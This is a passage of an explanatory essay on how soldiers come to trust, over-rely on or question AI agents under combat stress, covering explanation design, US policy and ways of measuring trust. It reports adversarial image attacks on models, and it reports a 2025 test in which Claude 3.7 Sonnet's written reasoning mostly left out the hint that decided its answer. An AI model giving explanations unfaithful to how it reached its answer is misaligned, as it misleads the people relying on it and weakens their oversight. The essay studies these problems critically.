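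The evidence is weak that stress shifts people from deliberate choice to habit, though many psychologists have thought it does. Such a shift would matter for soldiers, whom armies drill until they respond automatically. In *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) taught 129 people to produce colours by pressing keys in response to pictures. They then stressed about half of them, some with a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of a jury, others with a procedure that added physical stress. Everyone then practised new responses to the same pictures for money, over 784 trials, until these became habits. In the final test, the habit sometimes conflicted with the key that would produce the right colour. The stressed participants followed the habit no more often than the others did, and the study was large enough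 that it would probably have detected even a small effect.

Some earlier experiments found a shift to habit, but a few found it only in people with a strong hormonal response to stress or a small working memory. A mock interview is also much less stressful than a firefight, and an hour of pressing keys builds a weaker habit than a Patriot crew's drills. The shift to habit in combat is therefore plausible but unproven. Stress also doesn't distort every kind of choice. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, a meta-analysis of 11 studies, found that stress did not consistently make people prefer a small reward now to a larger one later.

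Stress and haste make team members discuss alternatives less. Neerincx and colleagues describe groups under time pressure that focus on finishing quickly and agreeing, and so risk settling on an answer too early. Automation may have a similar effect even without stress. Hay cites NASA experiments in which flight crews with electronic checklists followed wrong automated cues more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews with paper ones. If both effects occur in a command post, a colleague who suspects an error may not mention it, much as nobody on the *Vincennes* took up the suggestion that the aircraft was a commercial flight. Hay concedes that nobody yet knows how strong automation bias will be in Army units under combat stress.

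### What time pressure does

People can face a deadline without danger, as the analysts with a schedule of targets did, and soldiers can spend hours under shellfire with nothing to decide. In practice, one often leads to the other. Neerincx and colleagues note that expecting a deadline can stress people before it arrives.

In the 1980s the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson described how people adapt when they have less time. At first they do the same work faster. When that isn't enough, they leave out information, usually what they consider less important. Under severe pressure they change strategy. The operator with the truck might first look more quickly at its shape, its route and the vehicles around it. With less time she would look only at its shape. Eventually she might accept any identification with a score above 80 per cent without assessing the video,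 so nothing visible in it would affect whether she overrides the agent.

Neerincx and colleagues point out that experts often develop simple rules that work well when time is short, so the harm from a deadline depends on the person's expertise. A rule based on the AI's confidence scores will work only if the scores are accurate in the situation at hand.

Over-reliance can rise even if the operator's strategy and her trust in the agent stay the same. Many psychologists model a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, and a deadline may lower that threshold. Suppose each glance at the truck points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and the operator decides when one answer leads the other by three glances. She takes about six glances on average and is right 93 per cent of the time. If she is in a hurry and settles for a lead of two, she takes between three and four glances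 on average and is right 84 per cent of the time.

Now suppose she counts the agent's label as one glance in its favour before she starts looking.

| | Wrong labels she accepts | Correct labels she rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried (lead of three) | 18% | 3% |
| Hurried (lead of two) | 41% | 5% |

Hurrying more than doubles her over-reliance but adds only about two percentage points to her under-reliance, because the label now supplies half of the lead she needs. She may still be better off with the agent. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, she gets 88 per cent of her hurried decisions right with the label and 84 per cent without it. These numbers are invented, and looking again would help a real operator less than it does in the model, because repeated glances at the same blurred video would be less independent.

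She also has to decide when to stop looking. Waiting might give her a clearer view, or the truck might reach the trees.

### Fatigue, noise and physical load

*Ad libitum caffeine consumption, cognitive performance, and sleep in special forces soldiers* (Erez, Lieberman and colleagues, 2024) reports on 28 Israeli soldiers in a 96-hour exercise. The soldiers slept 12.7 hours in total and marched 108.5 kilometres with loads of up to 40 per cent of their body weight. After 50 hours they rated themselves roughly twice as sleepy, and their mood was worse. Yet their average reaction time on a ten-minute test did not change measurably over the four days.

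US Navy SEAL recruits did worse, according to *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy*, a 2026 review. Severe sleep loss during "Hell Week" training markedly reduced their shooting accuracy and slowed their reactions within 72 hours. The two groups slept and trained differently, and 28 people are too few to rule out a modest slowing. Neither result measures whether a tired soldier would notice that an agent's identification makes no sense. A soldier can be too tired to notice this and still press a key promptly when a signal appears.

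Separating the causes is harder still. Hinde, Wright and Walker (2026), in *Understanding stressors in combination*, explain that researchers have mostly studied stressors one at a time, although soldiers meet several at once. Two stressors together may do more or less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Field studies seldom show which, because researchers cannot rearrange a military course to suit an experiment. In one study they describe, researchers did manage to vary the food given to 24 soldiers who slept less than two hours out of 107. Those who ate 8,000 kilocalories a day lost as much physical performance as those who ate 1,500.

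In a simulated deployment, some firefighters slept four hours a night instead of eight, some worked in temperatures of 33 to 35 degrees, and some did both. Mental performance fell furthest in the group that did both. Its members also rated their own performance lower than the others did, so they seem to have noticed at least part of the decline. A tired soldier who notices the same thing may rely more on an agent, which could be the right decision if heat and lost sleep have not affected the agent as well.

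Staal's 2004 review for NASA, *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, treats noise as a possible stressor alongside heat, workload and fatigue. Noise can also drown out a spoken warning. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on sharing decisions with agents, note that soldiers need light, quiet equipment that the enemy cannot easily observe. They describe a field experiment in which soldiers wearing a vest that signalled by touch responded faster and more accurately than those using traditional signals. A vest can signal a soldier to look left but can't convey much about why.

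### The enemy and the missing feedback

Unlike a bad purchase, a missile strike cannot be undone. Doctors and pilots also make irreversible decisions, and in their work, as in combat, doing nothing can kill. Such stakes could make commanders rely on AI less or more. Barnes and colleagues expect the public to forgive a computer's fatal error less readily than a person's, which might make commanders wary of AI agents. Hay sees an incentive to follow them, because a commander who trusts his own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who followed the AI can say that he used the most advanced tool available.

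A sharper difference is that combat involves an enemy, which Kott and Stump call a concern "above all others". An enemy can jam an agent's communications, infect it with malware or deceive it, for example by slightly altering an image so that a trained model misclassifies it. Kott and Stump cite research in which such attacks worked in real-world settings, required no inside knowledge of the model and were very hard to detect.

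In combat, the enemy can exploit an AI agent's errors, which makes it harder for soldiers to calibrate their trust in the agent. If the agent sometimes mistakes drainpipes for launch tubes, the operator can learn roughly how often this happens and allow for it. But once the enemy discovers the mistake, he can put drainpipes on more lorries, and the old error rate is no longer reliable. He gains most by fooling the agent where soldiers trust it most. Hay adds that people who use generative AI tend to arrive at similar solutions, which could make a unit's actions easier to predict.

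Civilian AI systems also face adversaries. Fraudsters try to get past banks' detection software, and some sellers buy false reviews to rank higher on shopping sites. Research on fraud and computer security may therefore be more useful than research on driving for understanding how adversaries affect the use of AI in combat.

An enemy who keeps changing tactics also leaves developers with little useful data. Kott and Stump contrast battlefield images, which are full of half-hidden objects, with ImageNet, a training set in which each picture has one main labelled object. In a talk reported by MeriTalk, a technology news site, Kott called combat images "dirty", meaning full of noise and distortion. If developers have tested an agent mainly on clean pictures, they cannot tell the operator how far to trust a confidence score of 87 per cent at dusk.

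The operator could learn to correct the score if she found out when the agent was wrong, but in combat she often doesn't. If she passes the truck on for a strike, nobody may ever inspect the wreck. If she rejects the identification and the truck disappears under the trees, she may never learn whether it was carrying a launcher. She may make hundreds of decisions during a tour and have little idea how many were right. Kott and Stump also warn that an unsuitable action can happen to work, and a person can draw the wrong lesson from that as easily as a machine can.

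Broken communications make this worse, because they cut her off from other sources just when she needs a second opinion. If the agent normally uses a distant computer, it may also have to fall back on a smaller one, and the trust she formed in it earlier may then be too high. A 2012 US Defense Department directive, quoted by Barnes and colleagues, addresses part of the problem by requiring that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not choose new targets by themselves when they lose contact with their operators.

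### Orders, close dependence and quick trust

An AI agent is nominally subordinate to the soldier using it. Barnes and colleagues compare it to a soldier who serves under a commander and may show initiative within the commander's intent. Hay describes how, in practice, people may defer to the agent because its precise, confident answers sound authoritative. Orders can strengthen this deference, because a soldier seldom chooses the system he works with and may have to explain rejecting its advice to the officer who told him to use it. Hospitals and airlines also have hierarchies and procedures, but a doctor can resign more easily than a soldier.

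Some military systems act unless a person stops them. Barnes and colleagues describe a missile defence system that an operator can override until a critical time limit, after which it responds automatically. An operator who is still undecided at the limit has relied on the system, whether or not she trusts it. Neerincx and colleagues argue that meaningful human control depends on who decides, when they can decide, and how long they have.

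Supervising several robots creates a similar dependence. Engineers estimate how long a robot can safely go without attention and how long each check takes. If a robot can go 60 seconds and a check takes 20, one person can supervise about four robots in rotation. Barnes and colleagues object that combat is too volatile for such a timetable, since three robots may need help at once. The operator then has to leave two of them without help, even if she trusts none of them.

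*From Reliability to Fit*, published by the U.S. Army War College, describes command systems in which machines sort the data, spot anomalies and suggest explanations, while people concentrate on what the result means. Command staffs that depend on agents for this work have less knowledge with which to check the result than if they had done the work themselves.

Soldiers may have to extend this trust quickly. In 1996 the organisational researchers Debra Meyerson, Karl Weick and Roderick Kramer used the term "swift trust" for the trust that forms in temporary groups such as film crews. The members have no shared history, so they first trust each other on the basis of role and reputation, then adjust as they work together. A soldier attached to a new unit can trust a medic or a radio operator in this way because he knows roughly what their training involved.

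A soldier has less evidence for judging an unfamiliar agent. Kott and Stump expect machines from many manufacturers, trained in different ways, to meet on the battlefield, where experience with one may not help him judge the next. Alliances add machines built by other countries. In an Army article republished by DefenceTalk, Alun Preece of Cardiff University says that soldiers will need their partners' surveillance systems to give some reasons for their output. That is a reasonable aim, but no one has shown that an explanation calibrates trust in the first hour of a new partnership. A soldier may rely on the agent simply because his commander issued it. The need for quick trust is not unique to combat, since trauma teams and airline crews also often consist of near-strangers.

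### Which civilian evidence applies

The four settings below overlap on some features and differ widely on others. The entries are typical cases, and each setting contains exceptions.

| | Shopping recommender | Driver assistance | Emergency medicine | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | As long as the shopper likes | Often a second or two in a hazard | Seconds to hours | Seconds under attack, hours or days in planning |
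| Stakes | A poor purchase | Injury or death | Injury or death | Death, sometimes of many people, including civilians and friendly troops |
| Adversary | Sellers who manipulate rankings | Rare | Rare | An enemy who deceives, jams and attacks |
| Feedback on errors | Quick, from clicks and returns | Usually immediate | Frequent, but sometimes late or missing | Often late, missing or misleading |
| Freedom to decline the system | Almost complete | Usually high, since the driver can take over | Limited by protocol, with room to override | Limited by orders, and some systems act unless stopped |

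Combat differs from commercial use of AI mainly because an enemy may cause an agent's errors and soldiers rarely learn of them. Each problem makes the other worse, since soldiers who don't learn of the errors will be slow to notice that somebody is causing them.

Emergency medicine and aviation share most of the rest. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review of research on pilots, describes emergencies in which crews carry out rarely practised procedures under high workload, time pressure and ambiguous indications, which would also describe a Patriot control station. Neerincx and colleagues treated the fields together when they consulted experts from healthcare, defence and emergency response. They arrived at six guidelines for planning:

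- forecast what is coming
- reassign tasks as workload changes
- rehearse routines in advance
- adjust how much information people receive
- build checks on trust into the work
- monitor the team continuously

Several of these guidelines have people do their thinking before the deadline, when they can still do it properly. The guidelines are based on published research and two workshops, so they are proposals that still need field testing.

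If emergency doctors ignore a long explanation when a patient is deteriorating, an operator with twenty seconds to decide will probably ignore one too. A study in which doctors' trust became well calibrated after a hundred cases with known outcomes would be less safe to apply to combat, because the operator may never learn how her cases turned out. A civilian study might also find that people catch more errors when an agent highlights the evidence it used, but in combat they could catch fewer if the enemy had planted that evidence.

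Hay wants the Army to fill such gaps by using agents at its combat training centres and varying fatigue, stress and tempo. An opposing force there can try to deceive the sensors, and instructors can record whether the truck really carried a launcher, although the soldiers would still know that their lives were not under threat from an enemy.

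## What an explanation has to achieve

A soldier in combat seldom finds out which of an agent's answers were wrong, so she learns little from experience about how it behaves. An explanation can make up for some of that. Before the agent acts, the explanation should let her predict what the agent will do. It should then help her notice when the agent faces a situation it cannot handle, and help her decide whether to accept its advice in the time she has. Afterwards, it should help her learn from what happened.

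A captain might lead six supply trucks with an agent that proposes routes. If he knows that the agent avoids any bridge with a damage report, he won't be surprised when it proposes a route away from the river. If he knows that its map of the next valley is two years old, he will rely on it less there. At a junction, he needs to decide quickly whether to take the turn it proposes. In the evening, he may want to know why it chose the road where two trucks got stuck.

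The agent can help least with noticing its own incompetence, because it would have to recognise what it doesn't know. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, a robot with no data on where it could shelter from enemy fire is supposed to tell its operator so. That works when data is missing, but if the enemy has planted a false report of a flood, the agent has data and detects no problem. The captain can then catch the error only if the agent shows him that it is relying on the report.

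An explanation that succeeds at one task may still fail at the others. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites a search-and-rescue experiment in which people came to understand their robot better, but the team did not necessarily perform better.

### The SAT model

Chen and her colleagues sorted what an agent should show into three levels, which they called the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. They adapted the levels from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness as perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. Endsley's levels describe what a person knows about the whole situation, while the SAT levels describe what an interface tells the person about the agent. The convoy agent might produce these messages:

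| Level | What the interface shows | Message to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goal and proposed action | On Route Blue to the depot. Proposed: left onto Route Green at next junction. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Patrol reported bridge on Blue damaged at 06:10. Green is the shortest route without a bridge. |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, and the uncertainty | Green adds 25 to 40 minutes. Arrival before dark likely. No report on Green's surface for nine days. |

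Only the level 2 message explains why the agent proposes the turn. The 87 per cent score beside the truck in the drone video would belong to level 3.

Real messages can be much shorter. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a simulated convoy agent called RoboLeader that gave "Dense Fog ahead" as its reason for changing route. A longer version, "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", added the age of the report, and in one experiment people did worse with it than with the reason alone. The addition was ambiguous because a driver could also take it to mean that the fog was an hour away or would last an hour.

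In Endsley's model, people build understanding on what they have perceived, but the SAT levels are independent, so an interface can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action (level 1) and the projected outcome (level 3). The designer could then omit level 2, the explanation.

Without level 2, the captain would learn only that Green is slower and will probably get him there, so he would have little reason to object. With level 2, he might remember that engineers repaired the bridge at seven. The 2018 article makes a similar point about an agent that plans around three constraints, one of which no longer matters. A person with a new intelligence report can tell the agent to ignore that constraint, but only if the agent has said it is using the constraint.

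Knowing the reason for the advice also helps the captain after he rejects it. Chen and colleagues list a case that the usual division into over-reliance and under-reliance misses, in which the operator rightly overrides a wrong agent but then makes a wrong correction. A captain who knows only that Green is a doubtful choice may pick something worse, but if he knows that the agent wanted to avoid one bridge, he can send a scout to check it.

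Level 2 can use graphics instead of words. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed display in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach a target, and more or less opaque depending on how well its equipment suits the task. An operator could see at a glance why the agent hadn't chosen the nearest vehicle. But a single icon can encode too much information. Another team put five kinds of evidence about trust into one icon, and Chen and colleagues objected that it had too many combinations to remember, some of them nearly identical.

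The 2018 article extended the model so that information also flows from the soldier to the agent. In one example, a robot carries supplies for an infantry squad and displays its estimate of what the squad is doing. If it shows the soldiers as resting when they have taken cover, they know that its next move may be wrong. The article also proposes a chat box for telling a planning agent about goals and constraints, and notes that this would require either a well-trained user or an agent that reads ordinary language well. Language models now largely meet the second requirement, but soldiers still can't type into a chat box while under fire.

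The SAT model lists what to show but does not predict how much any item will help. Experiments have found that adding levels helps in some tasks but not in others. The model also does not imply that a transparent interface will always increase trust. Chen and colleagues expect such an interface to lower trust in an unreliable agent, as calibration requires.

### What trust can rest on

The three messages concern one junction, but the captain also needs to know whether the agent routes convoys well in general. Lee and See start from the premise that people often cannot fully understand a complex machine, so they rely on it according to how much they trust it. Lee and See identify three bases for that trust. Performance is what the agent does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the task. Purpose is what its designers built it for.

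Chen and colleagues illustrate purpose, process and performance with an unmanned vehicle. Its operator should know that its current purpose is to detect threats along a route. For process, the operator should know whether its algorithm only monitors an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. For performance, the operator should know that the vehicle tends to be unreliable in certain terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser pointer.

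Soldiers can go wrong when they understand only one of a system's performance, process and purpose. The Patriot crews of 2003 had seen what looked like good performance, but they didn't know the process well enough to expect the software to mistake a friendly jet for a missile. At Central Command in 2026, some staff misunderstood Maven's purpose and expected it to flag stale intelligence.

Performance is the easiest basis for trust to express as a number, but the first to mislead when conditions change. A record of 95 correct routes out of 100 on dry roads is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in the first week of rain. Someone who knows that the agent estimates travel time from old traffic data and ignores the state of the road surface can foresee that rain will be a problem before it causes an error.

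### When an explanation can be long

An agent's purpose and method change little during a mission, so soldiers can learn about them in advance. How long an explanation can be depends on the stage of the work.

| When | What the explanation should cover | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What the agent is for, how it works, where it has failed | Hours or days |
| Before action | Today's plan, its constraints, and what would make the agent change it | Minutes to an hour |
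| During action | What has changed and what to expect | Seconds, sometimes a few minutes |
| Review | What data the agent had, what it did with them, what happened | As long as the case deserves |

Explanations can be longer in training and review, where a soldier can also compare the agent's reasons with the correct answer. An instructor could show the drone operator forty images of trucks that the agent mistook for launchers, with the part that misled it marked in each. After that training, she might need only the word "drainpipes?" on her screen to know what to check.

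A briefing before action can be fairly long, but it cannot cover everything. The philosopher Nathan Wood points out that an agent asked to explain in advance what it might do would have to list every factor it could meet, including angles of approach, temperature and lighting. The full list would be too long to use, and a shorter one might leave out the factor that mattered. A more practical briefing would give the captain the few conditions under which the agent changes its plan.

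### Whether reading it is worth the time

During action, every second of reading has a price. An explanation is worth reading when

(chance of a right decision with it − chance without it) × value of being right > expected loss from the delay.

The value of being right is how much better the right decision turns out than the wrong one. Suppose this value is 100 points for the captain's choice of route, and that he chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time without an explanation.

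He is now 12 seconds from the junction. A full explanation would take him six seconds to read and raise his chance of being right to 88 per cent. But the trucks have to slow down while he reads, and he loses an expected two points for each extra second they spend on an exposed stretch of road. A three-word cue, "bridge reported damaged", takes one second and raises his chance to 84 per cent.

The next morning he has ten minutes to approve a route before leaving a guarded depot. Each minute of delay there loses him half a point. He takes two minutes to consider the explanation, and his chance of being right rises to 90 per cent.

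| | Time to read | Gain in points | Loss from delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds, full explanation | 6 seconds | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| 12 seconds, three-word cue | 1 second | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 10 minutes, full explanation | 2 minutes | 10 | 1 | +9 |

At the junction, each second of reading has to add two percentage points to his chance of being right, whereas at the depot each minute has to add only half a point. Higher stakes make reading more worthwhile, but they don't necessarily favour the longer text. If the right route were worth 200 points and the penalty for delay stayed the same, the full explanation would gain four points overall and the cue six. An explanation that takes 15 seconds to read is useless at the junction whatever the stakes, because he will have driven past the turn before he finishes it.

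The numbers are invented, and the formula is easy to misuse. The chance "without it" should be his chance if he spent the same seconds on the best alternative. If six seconds of watching the drone's picture of the road would also bring him to 88 per cent, the explanation adds nothing. The gain can also be negative if the explanation makes him accept wrong routes more often. He can't do this arithmetic in a moving truck, so designers and commanders have to do it beforehand, using reading times measured on soldiers under load rather than engineers at their desks.

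Some of the dispute about whether explanations slow commanders down comes from counting the delay but not the mistakes that questioning an AI might prevent. In *Alien Oracles*, an essay on military decisions, Hill and Blair (2025) cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan in which leaders hesitated to act on an AI's recommendations and slowed their decisions by questioning its logic. Hill, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, present this as a conflict with the military's need for speed. But a wrong decision in a crisis between nuclear powers could be catastrophic, so a few hours of questioning may have been worth the delay. Whether it was depends on how much harm the delay would have done and whether the questioning improved the decisions.

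### Prediction without explanation

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (*Ethics and Information Technology*) that soldiers may not need explanations to predict an agent. He accepts that explanations help engineers design an AI system and find out why it went wrong, but he thinks training and close integration into a team matter far more for the soldiers who use it.

Wood begins with weapons that contain no AI, such as missiles that home in on radar signals. Their operators have to know when the weapons will work and when they won't. They can know this without knowing why, and Wood sees no reason why AI should always be different. If a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. If somebody is supervising it, a short explanation will leave out subtle factors that affected the decision, and a full one may take too long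 to read and require a computer scientist's training to understand.

Wood's alternative is modelled on the relationship between a combat dog and its handler. We can't observe a dog's thoughts, but a handler who has trained with one dog for years can predict it better than an animal psychologist who knows more about why dogs behave as they do. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy. He could tell a stranger that the sniffing becomes faster and more frantic when Buddy knows there is food nearby, but the stranger would not know how Buddy normally sniffs and so could not make the comparison. Wood therefore wants each AI system, or small group of linked systems, to have dedicated handlers who have trained with it from the start. He fears that armies will treat explainability as a formality and give the systems to people who barely know them.

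One of his examples is the shooting down of Flight 655, which he attributes to failures of teamwork rather than confusion about how Aegis worked. This is consistent with the tapes, which show that the correct altitude was on the displays.

Familiarity works as long as new situations resemble old ones. Wood says that developers cannot train a system on every scenario, angle and kind of weather, so it may act in novel ways in new situations. He makes the handler responsible for recognising those situations. A dog handler has some chance of doing that, because gunfire and smoke are obvious to him too. But a person may see nothing odd in an image that an enemy has slightly altered to fool a trained model, so an operator who knows her agent well could still have no idea that anything has changed. An explanation that highlights a strip of reflective tape as the evidence for a launcher would at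 least give her a reason to look again.

An AI system can also change faster than a dog, because an update can replace the model overnight and make the handler's detailed knowledge of its behavior out of date. A handler can learn how a system behaves only by finding out how her cases turned out, which combat often prevents. Wood's proposal is most convincing for a robotic vehicle whose crew trains with it for months. It is hard to see who would be the handler of a chatbot on a portal open to staff across the Pentagon.

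None of this proves that explanations succeed where familiarity fails. An agent that misreads an unfamiliar scene may also give a misleading reason for its answer, or report high confidence in it. Even Wood grants that knowing why a system makes certain choices might help soldiers learn more quickly when to use it. This supports detailed explanations in training and review, and brief ones or none in combat.

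### Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation can look like evidence while containing almost none. Wood takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which an image classifier examined a photograph of a dog. One heatmap highlighted the parts of the image that the classifier treated as evidence for a Siberian husky, and a second highlighted the parts it treated as evidence for a transverse flute. The two heatmaps looked remarkably similar.

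Someone who saw only the husky map would have found it reassuring because it highlighted the dog. The drone operator is in the same position when the agent highlights the tube on the truck. If her screen also showed the heatmap for "farm lorry" and it highlighted the same tube, she would see that the agent had shown her where it looked but not why it decided on a launcher. Checking the second map would take her a moment, but it might keep her from trusting the first.

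Wording can also influence a decision without adding information. Chen and colleagues review research in which people took more risks when a choice was described in terms of losses than when it was described in terms of success. They recommend that military displays show the chance of mission success. An 85 per cent chance that every truck arrives is the same forecast as a 15 per cent chance that at least one does not, so the designer's choice of wording nudges the captain. Scale has a similar effect. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, but the same change looks dramatic when expressed as a rise from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 99 to 1.

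Language models pose a more serious problem because they can write a convincing reason for any answer. Hill and Blair warn that an advanced AI may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation. They compare this to parents telling a child that Santa Claus left the presents under the tree. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model produced its answer.

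Hill and Blair argue this point, and the AI company Anthropic tested it in 2025. Its researchers gave models multiple-choice questions that contained a hint to the answer, then looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. In those cases, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. The questions were not military and the model is now old, so that figure can't be assumed to hold for a current agent in a command post. But the experiment shows that a model can write several paragraphs of reasoning and leave out what decided its answer.

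How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on what the soldier uses it for. Suppose the convoy agent's explanation for avoiding Route Blue is a damaged bridge, but it actually avoided the route because it tends to choose roads on the left of the map. The captain can still radio the patrol to ask about the bridge, and the answer will help him decide whether to use Blue. For this one decision, it is enough that the claim is true, relevant and quick to check. But if he uses the explanation to predict the agent's choices, he will wrongly expect it to choose Blue once engineers have repaired the bridge. The explanation will also mislead mission reviewers, who will correct the bridge data and leave the real fault in place.

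Hill and Blair propose an approach that doesn't need explanations. Several independently developed AIs would work on the same problem, much as artillery crews compare firing data that two people have calculated separately. The recommendation goes to the commander if the AIs agree, and a person investigates if they disagree. Suppose two agents give yes-or-no advice, each is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree in 68 cases out of 100 and be right in 64 of those, or 94 per cent, and people will have to examine the 32 cases where they disagree.

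The gain disappears if the agents make the same mistakes. In the worst case they always agree and are still right only 80 per cent of the time, while their agreement makes the advice look safer than it is. Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data, but that would not have helped with the school in Minab if every agent had read the same old database entry. The agents would also need independent sources, and many operations have only one source.

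### Explanations that adapt to the soldier

If a calm officer can use a longer explanation than a frightened one, the agent might try to detect the officer's state and adapt. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would estimate a person's stress, workload and emotion from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, combine these into an estimate of trust, and adjust the explanation accordingly. Someone with a high workload would get a short summary, and someone facing an unfamiliar task would get simpler content and more guidance. When stress makes a person doubt the system's reliability, the system might offer only a brief statement such as "High certainty: obstacle detected".

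Fernando and colleagues present this conceptual framework without testing it. The time argument supports shortening messages for an overloaded person. Inferring trust from bodily signals is harder, because a soldier's heart may race from the shelling rather than from anything the agent did.

One of the proposed rules conflicts with calibration. When the AI performs badly, the system would give "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust" and reinforce its apparent competence with confidence indicators. But the soldier may be right to trust the AI less after it makes an error, and reassuring her would make her more likely to follow the next one. A safer rule would adapt an explanation's length and timing to her state, and base its content on the AI's actual reliability.

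Maathuis and Cools model a different response to overload in a simulated human-AI team. When the simulated operator's mental load passes a safety threshold, the model reduces the agent's authority and slows the flow of tasks. A headquarters planning a strike for next week could do both, but a convoy under attack cannot slow the tasks because the enemy sets their pace. Reducing the agent's authority would also give the convoy's captain more to do.

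### What the US directive requires

US policy requires less than the SAT model does. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, requires the interfaces of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Status feedback belongs to level 1 of the SAT model, but the interface rules do not require a weapon to show the operator its reasoning or a projected outcome before each engagement.

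As Wood notes, the directive does address explainability, but it does so by requiring that relevant personnel be able to explain the technology and its data sources. Those personnel could be engineers or testers, so a weapon could comply even if its operator saw only a status light, as long as its developers understood it well. Wood defends an arrangement close to this one, provided that the operator has trained thoroughly with the weapon.

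The directive covers weapons, so it does not obviously apply to a convoy-routing agent, a chatbot that drafts intelligence reports or software that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which it says would require a new definition.

The directive's January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, so a newer version may have changed the interface rules.

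## How trust, understanding and stress are measured

Researchers have to compare the drone operator's decisions with and without the tube on a truck highlighted to find out whether the highlighting helps her. To explain why it helps, they also need to know what she believed, what she noticed and how much strain she was under. Of this information, a rating of her trust in the AI is the easiest to collect. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that researchers have mostly used such ratings to judge how people use AI, although recent experiments suggest that the ratings don't show whether reliance is appropriate.

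### Asking people how much they trust an agent

Many researchers measure trust with a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am wary of the system", from 1 to 7. Researchers combine the answers into one score or score trust and distrust separately. The checklist measures state trust, which is a person's attitude to an agent they have just used. Researchers measure trait trust, a person's general readiness to trust machines, with a different questionnaire before the person has used the agent.

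A trust rating of 5 out of 7 cannot show by itself that trust is calibrated, because nobody knows how reliable an agent must be to warrant a 5. Researchers can only check whether ratings rise and fall with reliability. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, did this with 14 military pilots and 14 people who had almost never flown. In an F-16 simulator, each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft to find and attack enemy air defences among decoys. Software combined the aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet during the mission, and the rating box blinked if they had not used it for 45 seconds.

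Average trust was 3.8 in missions where most recommendations were accurate and 2.4 where most were not. Both averages gave extra weight to ratings entered soon after participants learned whether a target had been real, which may have increased the difference between them.

A rating during the mission can record trust as it changes, but it also interrupts the pilot and prompts her to think about trust. A questionnaire after the mission avoids the interruption but relies on memory. In the F-16 study, scores on the later questionnaire correlated with how accurately people had identified targets (r = 0.41), while ratings during the mission showed no significant correlation. However, participants already knew how many targets they had got right when they filled in the questionnaire, which may have shaped their answers, so this result does not make it the better measure.

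### Recording what people do

Researchers can also log how often a person follows the agent, overrides it, checks its evidence or hands it a task. To measure appropriate reliance, they also have to compare each action with the right answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that made this comparison. Some of the experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but high agreement is good only if the AI was right in those cases.

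In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. Recording the first answer addresses a weakness in the earlier table of 100 pieces of advice, where an error counts as over-reliance even if the operator would have made it alone. For example, the operator might first answer correctly in 60 of the 80 cases where the agent is right and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. After seeing the advice, she ends with the same 82 correct decisions as in the table.

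- In 20 cases she was wrong at first and the agent was right. She switched to its answer in 12, so her "relative AI reliance" is 60 per cent.
- In 14 cases she was right at first and the agent was wrong. She kept her answer in 10, so her "relative self-reliance" is 71 per cent.

The agent therefore misled her only four times. She would have made the other six of her ten over-reliance errors without it.

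An operator with twenty seconds has no time to answer both before and after seeing the advice. Answering first may also change how she treats the advice, as the experiments with camouflaged soldiers suggested.

Counting checks comes closest to measuring automation bias because it shows whether a person looked for evidence. Participants in the F-16 simulator could open each aircraft's sensor data to check the combined score. From a log of those checks, researchers can distinguish a pilot who looked at the data before following the recommendation from one who followed it without looking, but they cannot tell how the pilot interpreted the data. Even if an eye tracker had recorded the air adviser on the *Vincennes* glancing at the altitude, that would not have proved that he took it in.

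### What seventeen aviators reported and did

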